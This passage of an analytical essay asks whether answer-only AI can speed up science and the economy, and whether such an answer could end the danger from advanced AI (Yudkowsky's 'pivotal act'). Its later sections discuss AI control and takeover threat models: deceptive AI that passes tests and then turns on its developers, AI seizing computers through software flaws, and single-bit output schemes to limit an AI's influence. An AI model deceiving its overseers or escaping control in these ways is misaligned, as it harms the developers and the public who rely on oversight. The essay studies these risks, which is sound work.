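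The last column describes AI that does every non-physical task, which includes more than answering questions. For example, cleaning a large dataset requires running programs on it. But a scientist could run code written by an answer-only system. This would take the scientist some time, but such a system could probably still deliver a large part of these gains.

### Better answers need fewer tests

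In the bottleneck calculation, AI speeds up thinking but the other 70 days stay the same. Better ideas, however, need fewer tests. If each candidate works with probability p, independently of the others, a laboratory needs 1/p tests on average to find one that works. Raising the hit rate from 1 percent to 11 percent, the rate that OpenAI's new small proteins achieved, reduces the expected number of tests from 100 to about 9.

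Suppose the laboratory had spent its 70 days testing 100 candidates one after another. At the higher hit rate, it would need about 6 days. With thinking down to 3 days, the project would take a little over 9 days instead of 100, so the scientists would work almost 11 times as fast. The speedup would come entirely from AI's better answers, without AI doing any of the laboratory work.

One anecdote that supports this reply is Co-Scientist's hypothesis about how pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. According to Google DeepMind, the system ranked it first of five possible explanations, while the team that had already found the answer had needed most of a decade. A laboratory that started at the top of the list would have needed to test only one idea. But this is a single success that Google chose to publicise, so it is weak evidence of how often the top suggestion is right.

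The reply is also limited because, even if every candidate worked, somebody would still have to test one to know that it worked. For a new drug, testing includes a trial in patients that may last for years. Laboratories also often test candidates side by side, as Onava presumably did with some of OpenAI's proteins. If 100 candidates fit on two plates, testing only 9 saves money but hardly any time.

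A higher hit rate at an early stage may not carry over to later stages. A protein that binds to its target can still be toxic, so even an AI that predicts binding perfectly could leave the failure rate in clinical trials unchanged. To shorten the whole process, AI has to predict the results of the slow, expensive tests, which have the fewest past results to learn from.

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. If better answers were already reducing the need for tests, backlogs should be shrinking, but so far AI seems to have increased the number of ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Co-Scientist at Google, similarly told R&D World that the difficulty is beginning to shift from running experiments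 to choosing which ones to run.

### How much time scientists save

The scientists in the survey reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half of them used AI every day. Doing 40 hours of work in 33 hours would be a speed-up of about 1.2 times, a respectable gain but far less than Amodei's tenfold acceleration of biology.

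Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89 percent of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking what it produced, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. About 44 percent of all the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

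These are people's own estimates, and the scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent enthusiastic AI users. The answers about bottlenecks are probably more reliable than the seven-hour estimate, because people can more easily tell what they are waiting for than how long a task would have taken without help. Codreanu and colleagues also found a tilt towards safer questions. If that continues, faster work may bring fewer of the surprising answers that make AI attractive.

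People also use AI for ideas less than the growth argument might suggest. In Anthropic's study, generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for only 4.2 percent of research sessions in the ordinary Claude app, although the scientists surveyed considered it the most important activity for new discoveries. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan and found that reading and writing made up over half of their scientific use. Even so, 98 percent of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Most of the current benefit therefore comes from answers that don't need to be novel, such as summaries, code and drafts.

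Autonomous laboratories could eventually work through the backlog, but they are expensive and can handle only some kinds of experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these are mostly chemistry experiments, and that anything involving animals is much harder to automate.

### Work that is not research

All of this assumes that the main benefit of AI will come through research. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, argued in 2025 that most of the value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. Research and development accounts for only part of past economic growth, and the rest includes investment in more and better equipment. Epoch AI also argued that a researcher's job draws on so many skills that an AI able to do all of it could do many other jobs too, so companies would be using AI in those jobs well before research was fully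 automated.

The small size of the research sector supports the argument. Research is only about 3 percent of the economy, so an AI that did all of it for free would directly save about 3 percent of what people spend. Any other gains have to come from people using the discoveries, which takes time, whereas a machine that does an accountant's work saves money in its first week.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model how the economy could change by 2030 as AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. These outcomes differ so much that the model is more useful for comparing assumptions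 than for predicting growth.

Not all of that work requires an AI that acts. A translator delivers a translation and a mathematician delivers a proof, and an AI could provide either as an answer. But many jobs, such as driving a taxi or cleaning a hospital, consist of actions that instructions alone can't replace. Better instructions may help the people who do these jobs, but most of the value Epoch AI had in mind comes from not needing those people.

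Even AI that acts may add little value in physical work for a long time. Anthropic's *Can we predict the jobs robots will do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. Because people are usually much cheaper, robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. AI that only gives answers could shorten this wait, for example by finding a cheaper design for a robot's hand.

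So the two views are partly about different periods. Over a few years, automating ordinary work could easily bring more value than faster research, as Epoch AI argues. Over many decades, discoveries compound, as in Jones's comparison of two growth rates, and research also produces the better machines that keep automation going.

### How fast organisations can change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society. They think the speed will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do, whether that is answering or acting. Two of them set out much of this view the year before in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

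Electricity is a good example of the delay. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. These changes required new buildings, different training and managers who were willing to try them, but not a better motor.

The same may be true of medicine. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, relays an example from Kapoor and colleagues in which AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether people could redesign the trials. An oracle might well suggest a better design, but regulators would have to accept it, hospitals would have to follow it, and patients would have to volunteer. Some of the delay is also justified. Before letting an AI's prediction replace part of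 a trial, a careful regulator would want to compare many such predictions with the results of real trials, and that comparison would take years.

New companies can form around a new technology, so adoption doesn't have to wait for old ones to adapt. This has happened before, and it seems likely in software, where a small company can reach customers quickly. It is harder in medicine, construction or energy, where a newcomer needs the same permits and trials as everyone else.

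A company that takes months to act on an AI's recommendations may also be tempted to let the AI act instead of reorganising its people. Letting the AI act may be quicker, but it gives up the separation between advice and action that made the answers safe to ask for. Much may depend on such choices in poor countries. Amodei's dream scenario for them is 20 percent growth a year, half from the spread of new technologies and half from economic decisions made with AI's help. The second half depends on governments and central banks taking good advice, or on someone giving the AI more control.

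### Who has to act

Benefits differ in who has to do something after the AI has produced its answer.

| Who has to act | Examples | What limits the value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody except the reader | A proof, a physics calculation, a translation | Whether readers can check the answer and have a use for it |
| People | A drug, a new material, a better design for a trial | Tests, money and organisations |
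| AI | A driverless taxi, a defence that stops a cyberattack within seconds, a laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments a day | Reliability, the price of machines, and how far people trust them |

The top row contains most of AI's famous successes so far, but probably the smallest share of the economic value, because few people need a proof. The middle row contains most of what people mean when they hope AI will cure diseases. Answers are enough there if people do the rest, as they already do with other people's discoveries. In the bottom row, the work is too fast, too plentiful or too cheap for a person to be involved in each step.

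Economists use the bottleneck argument to lower expectations of AI, but it also implies that less is lost by keeping AI in the middle row. Suppose a new drug needs 60 months of trials, and designing it takes a month if people review every step but only a week if an agent does everything. The agent saves about three weeks out of 61 months, or roughly 1 percent. Software has no such trials, and removing the reviewer can halve the time a task takes. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to let AI act in software, where it can already do so most easily.

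## Whether an answer alone could be pivotal

Yudkowsky thinks the most important use of advanced AI has a deadline, because someone has to stop careless developers before they destroy the world. He calls an action that achieves this a pivotal act. If an answer alone could be pivotal, people might get through the most dangerous period with a system that only answers questions.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks somebody must act

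Yudkowsky explained his reasoning in the 2021 conversation with Ngo. He expects AI to eventually become powerful enough that one careless developer could kill everybody. In the best case, only a few cautious developers have such AI for the first three months to two years. Then others catch up, and one of them won't be cautious. So one of the early developers has to use its AI to remove the danger before then. Yudkowsky knows of nothing people could do without such AI that would be enough, because if there were, they could do it now.

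Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to build tiny self-replicating machines, release them into the open air and have them melt every GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs most advanced AI. He says he has a different act in mind, which would be easier to do safely but is also far from politically acceptable. He uses the GPU example to show roughly how much power that act would take, and in 2022 he called the example a mild overestimate.

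The example requires action in the open world because the chips are spread across it. The machines would have to find GPUs in data centres and homes on every continent, tell them apart from other electronics, and leave everything else alone, including people. An AI could write instructions for building the machines, but anyone who followed them would be releasing the same machines.

Yudkowsky doesn't think a weaker act would help. He points out that a sponge is very safe, but owning one does not stop a competitor from building dangerous AI six months later. He argues that anything safe merely because it is weak is too weak to stop every competitor.

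Ngo asked whether this view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if proving theorems could by itself achieve a pivotal act, without anyone having to explain the theorems to people, it would immediately become "the obvious line of research to pursue". He added that he still wouldn't know how to build such an AI safely. To describe a case where proving the ABC conjecture would be enough, he had to imagine aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof.

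AI can now write proofs of that kind. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean users checked in November, went further, since nobody had proved that theorem before. But nobody has found a theorem whose proof would make the world safe.

### Why people might be unable to check the answer

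In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. One of them is that there is no pivotal answer that people could check first and then use safely. The argument has four steps:

1. People can't perform a pivotal act today, so an AI that finds one must know something they don't.
2. Its answer takes effect through the real world, which is huge and which people only partly understand.
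3. People who don't know enough to make the plan don't know enough to work out everything it will do.
4. If people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plans in some domain, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain.

The first step leaves out work that people know how to do but lack the resources to do. For example, experts have known for decades how to prove that a program is free of certain bugs, but they have rarely had the time.

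The second step is right about anything people build or do. It matters less for a proof, which is correct or incorrect whatever the world is like, although people may still use a correct proof badly.

The third step assumes that people who can't find a plan can't check it either, which isn't always true. A chess player may spend all evening looking for a forced mate in three moves, then see the solution and confirm it in a few minutes by going through the possible replies. This works because the player knows all the rules. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger when people don't know the rules, as with the air conditioner in the tenth century.

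The chess problem also counts against the fourth step, since whoever solved it may be a far better player than the person checking the solution. But the checker only has to determine whether the king can escape, while someone reviewing a plan for the real world has to determine whether any of its many possible effects will be seriously harmful.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that in almost every field of research and development, verifying a result is much easier than producing it. Each of them may be right about some answers.

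### A solution to AI alignment

The most direct candidate for a pivotal answer is a method for building AI that reliably does what people want. In 2021, Ngo suggested having AI produce something close to this, and Yudkowsky thought that would be even more dangerous than having AI design tiny machines.

It is also unclear whether people could check such a solution. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that most of his disagreement with Christiano comes from Christiano's belief that verifying solutions is generally easy. A commenter on that post argues more narrowly that if people's survival depends on an AI system having just one hard-to-verify property, they can't safely leave the system's alignment to someone else.

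Suppose an AI must have 20 properties to be safe, and reviewers can confirm 19 of them. The last is that it won't turn on its developers once it is strong enough to succeed. A deceptive AI and an honest one could behave identically in every test before that point, so confirming the other 19 would not show that the AI is safe.

Christiano accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first try that matters. But he thinks that before then they can learn a lot from experiments and failures, and can study this kind of deception. That seems right, and it makes checking less hopeless than Yudkowsky suggests. Results from weaker systems may still not apply to stronger ones.

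Even a correct solution would be pivotal only if every developer capable of building dangerous AI used it, including those who saw no need for it. If it made AI slower or more expensive, some developers probably wouldn't use it. The first developer to have the solution could instead use it to build a safe agent that stopped the others, but then the agent would perform the pivotal act, and the answer would only have made that act possible.

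### A design for people to build

People could also ask for the design of a powerful new technology and build it themselves. Yudkowsky objects that nobody could understand a design powerful enough to matter. It might consist of megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators that put trillions of atoms in place, and no person could work out what all the instructions were for. He therefore sees little benefit in having an AI print its plans instead of carrying them out. He argues that any plan strong enough to save the world is also dangerous in human hands, and that an AI that produces only weaker plans is of almost no use.

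Shah thought the separation was worth more than that. A printed plan could kill everyone only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out never realised what it would do. An AI would need more intelligence to write such a plan than to write one that merely worked. Shah thought there was a real chance that people could get a pivotal act from AI before it was that intelligent.

Builders can also test parts of a design as they go, as the laboratory did with OpenAI's proteins. But testing takes time, and Yudkowsky allows two years at most. A machine that copies itself might spread fast enough, but a mistake in it could also spread before anyone noticed. If people build a technology one factory at a time, they have more chances to find mistakes, but competitors also have more time to catch up.

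Less ambitious designs would be easier to check. For example, an AI might design a tamper-proof meter that reports how much computing a data centre is doing. Engineers could take a few apart and try to make them give false readings. But governments would then have to agree to install the meters everywhere, and a better design would do little to speed up that negotiation.

### A proof reported in a single bit

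An answer can also be too short to contain a harmful message. For example, people state a theorem, an AI looks for a proof, and a program checks the proof inside a sealed computer. If the proof is correct, the computer outputs a 1 at a time fixed in advance. Otherwise it outputs nothing. Assuming the checker works, the AI can't get a false theorem approved, so all it can do is withhold the proof of a true one.

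A single bit seems almost useless for building anything. If the theorem states that some machine meets a certain specification, the 1 tells people that such a machine is possible, but not how to make it. They can find out more by asking further questions. Suppose that every design is a string of n zeros and ones, and that at least one of them meets the specification:

1. People ask the AI to prove either that some valid design begins with 0 or that none does.
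2. If some valid design begins with 0, they write down 0. Otherwise the first digit must be 1.
3. They ask the same question about the next digit, keeping the digits they already have.
4. After n questions, they have a complete design.

A one-megabyte design would need about 8 million questions. The result is always the valid design that comes first in numerical order, so the AI can't choose one that also serves some purpose of its own. The most it can do is stop the process by failing to give a proof.

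This is an elegant way to limit the AI's influence, but it doesn't make the design safe. If the specification doesn't mention poison, the first machine that meets it might be poisonous. The specification also has to describe the physical world accurately enough for the theorem to be true of a real machine. And proving that no valid design begins with 0 may be far harder than finding one that does.

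A single bit can also be valuable to people who have prepared for it. The December announcement about weaknesses in cryptography was close to a single bit, since organisations learned little more from it than that they should replace their encryption sooner. For a bit to be pivotal, people would need a plan that lacked only that bit. For example, they might have designed an advanced AI and be waiting for a proof that it was safe. But nobody knows how to state "this AI is safe" as a theorem.

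### Software proved secure

Verified software is the only candidate that AI has already produced in large amounts. It could matter because an AI that wanted to take over computers would look for flaws in their software, as human attackers do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI can now find and exploit such flaws so easily that the standard defences are no longer sufficient. The report, published in October, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. (A library is a collection of code that other programs use.)

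According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz tests software by fuzzing, which means running a program on a huge number of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. Fuzzing can't cover every input. There are 2^64 possible inputs of just 8 bytes, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

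A proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs at once. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that software turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements. Claude then used Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, to prove that no input up to a set size would make the compiled program fail. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

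Claude's proofs came to about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the 2009 verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The seL4 proof was more ambitious because it showed that the code did exactly what its specification required, while most of Claude's proofs showed only that a program would not fail in certain ways.

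EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantees. The gaps in the right-hand column follow from those limits.

| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points that the fuzz tests used | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Every input under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong results that set off none of these |
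| Compiled code in a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor | Other processors, and faults in real hardware |

The processor matters because most servers and many personal computers use x86, which Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains is much harder to model than RISC-V. This announcement came a week after Anthropic's and presents what Leip believes is the first published proof to cover the complete run of an x86 Linux program, so the gap between x86 and RISC-V may not last long.

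Rocq can check the proofs, but people have to decide whether the statements are worth proving. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes what can go wrong when an AI also writes the specification. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude returned a model that closely followed an appendix to a well-known paper on the general method. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code.

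The project with Theorem avoided much of this problem by starting from existing tests and proving things about the compiled code itself. But the absence of crashes is a limited guarantee, since a program that accepts every password might never crash. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but still feels little confidence when someone says they have formally verified their system, because such systems can have bugs.

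A proof also protects nobody until people install the corrected software. Maintainers have to accept the changes, companies have to include them in their products, and users have to update their devices. In its separate programme for finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic (2026) tells maintainers privately and gives them time to issue a fix before it publishes the details. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying small, widely used programs and making concrete plans to get the results adopted. Someone has to repeat the proof whenever the code changes, though AI should make that fairly easy.

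Popular libraries could probably become much safer within Yudkowsky's two years, but many old devices would never receive the updates. Even perfect software everywhere would not be pivotal in his sense, because a careless developer could still train a dangerous AI on its own computers. Perfect software would only make it harder for that AI to take over other people's computers.

### Whether any single act is needed

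Christiano thinks help of this kind counts for a lot, because he considers the whole idea of a pivotal act misguided. Safe AI systems could speed up alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the dangers of unsafe ones, and use up opportunities that an unsafe AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Fixing software flaws before such an AI can use them seems a good example of the last. None of these contributions would have to be decisive. Christiano still thinks there is a good chance that AI will permanently take control from humanity.

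Christiano also objects on political grounds. Many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses would require one company to have overwhelming power and then use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same power would let the company dictate anything else it liked. Governments would see that as a threat to their existence, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond.

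In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch worries about the effects of planning a pivotal act, before anyone carries it out. He argues that a laboratory known to be planning to burn the world's GPUs would frighten its competitors, who would then race to carry out their own pivotal acts first. The laboratory would also need employees willing to violate other companies' property rights and other countries' borders, and its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether one of them would steal the AI and use it against the company.

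Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal. He concludes that no single institution should attempt a pivotal act. Many institutions could instead bring about a pivotal outcome by each doing part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Several countries and companies could each design, build or install part of it.

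Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs in order to be frank about how scary such measures are. Another participant suspected that any system able to recognise rogue AI would be complicated enough for the AI to hack.

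These are serious objections to the pulse devices, but they hardly apply to the more secure internet. Nobody has to be forced to install a corrected library, and those who install it benefit even if others don't install it. An answer-only system could produce many such contributions, including proofs, repairs and evidence that a particular AI is dangerous, and leave people to act on them.

How much this would help depends on how the danger develops. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent a year, the chance of surviving ten years is about 35 percent. Five independent measures that each cut the yearly risk by 13 percent would together halve it, raising the chance of survival to about 60 percent. Yudkowsky expects something close to certain disaster once enough developers have the technology. If the risk were 99 percent a year, the same five measures would leave about a one in a thousand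 chance of surviving the ten years.
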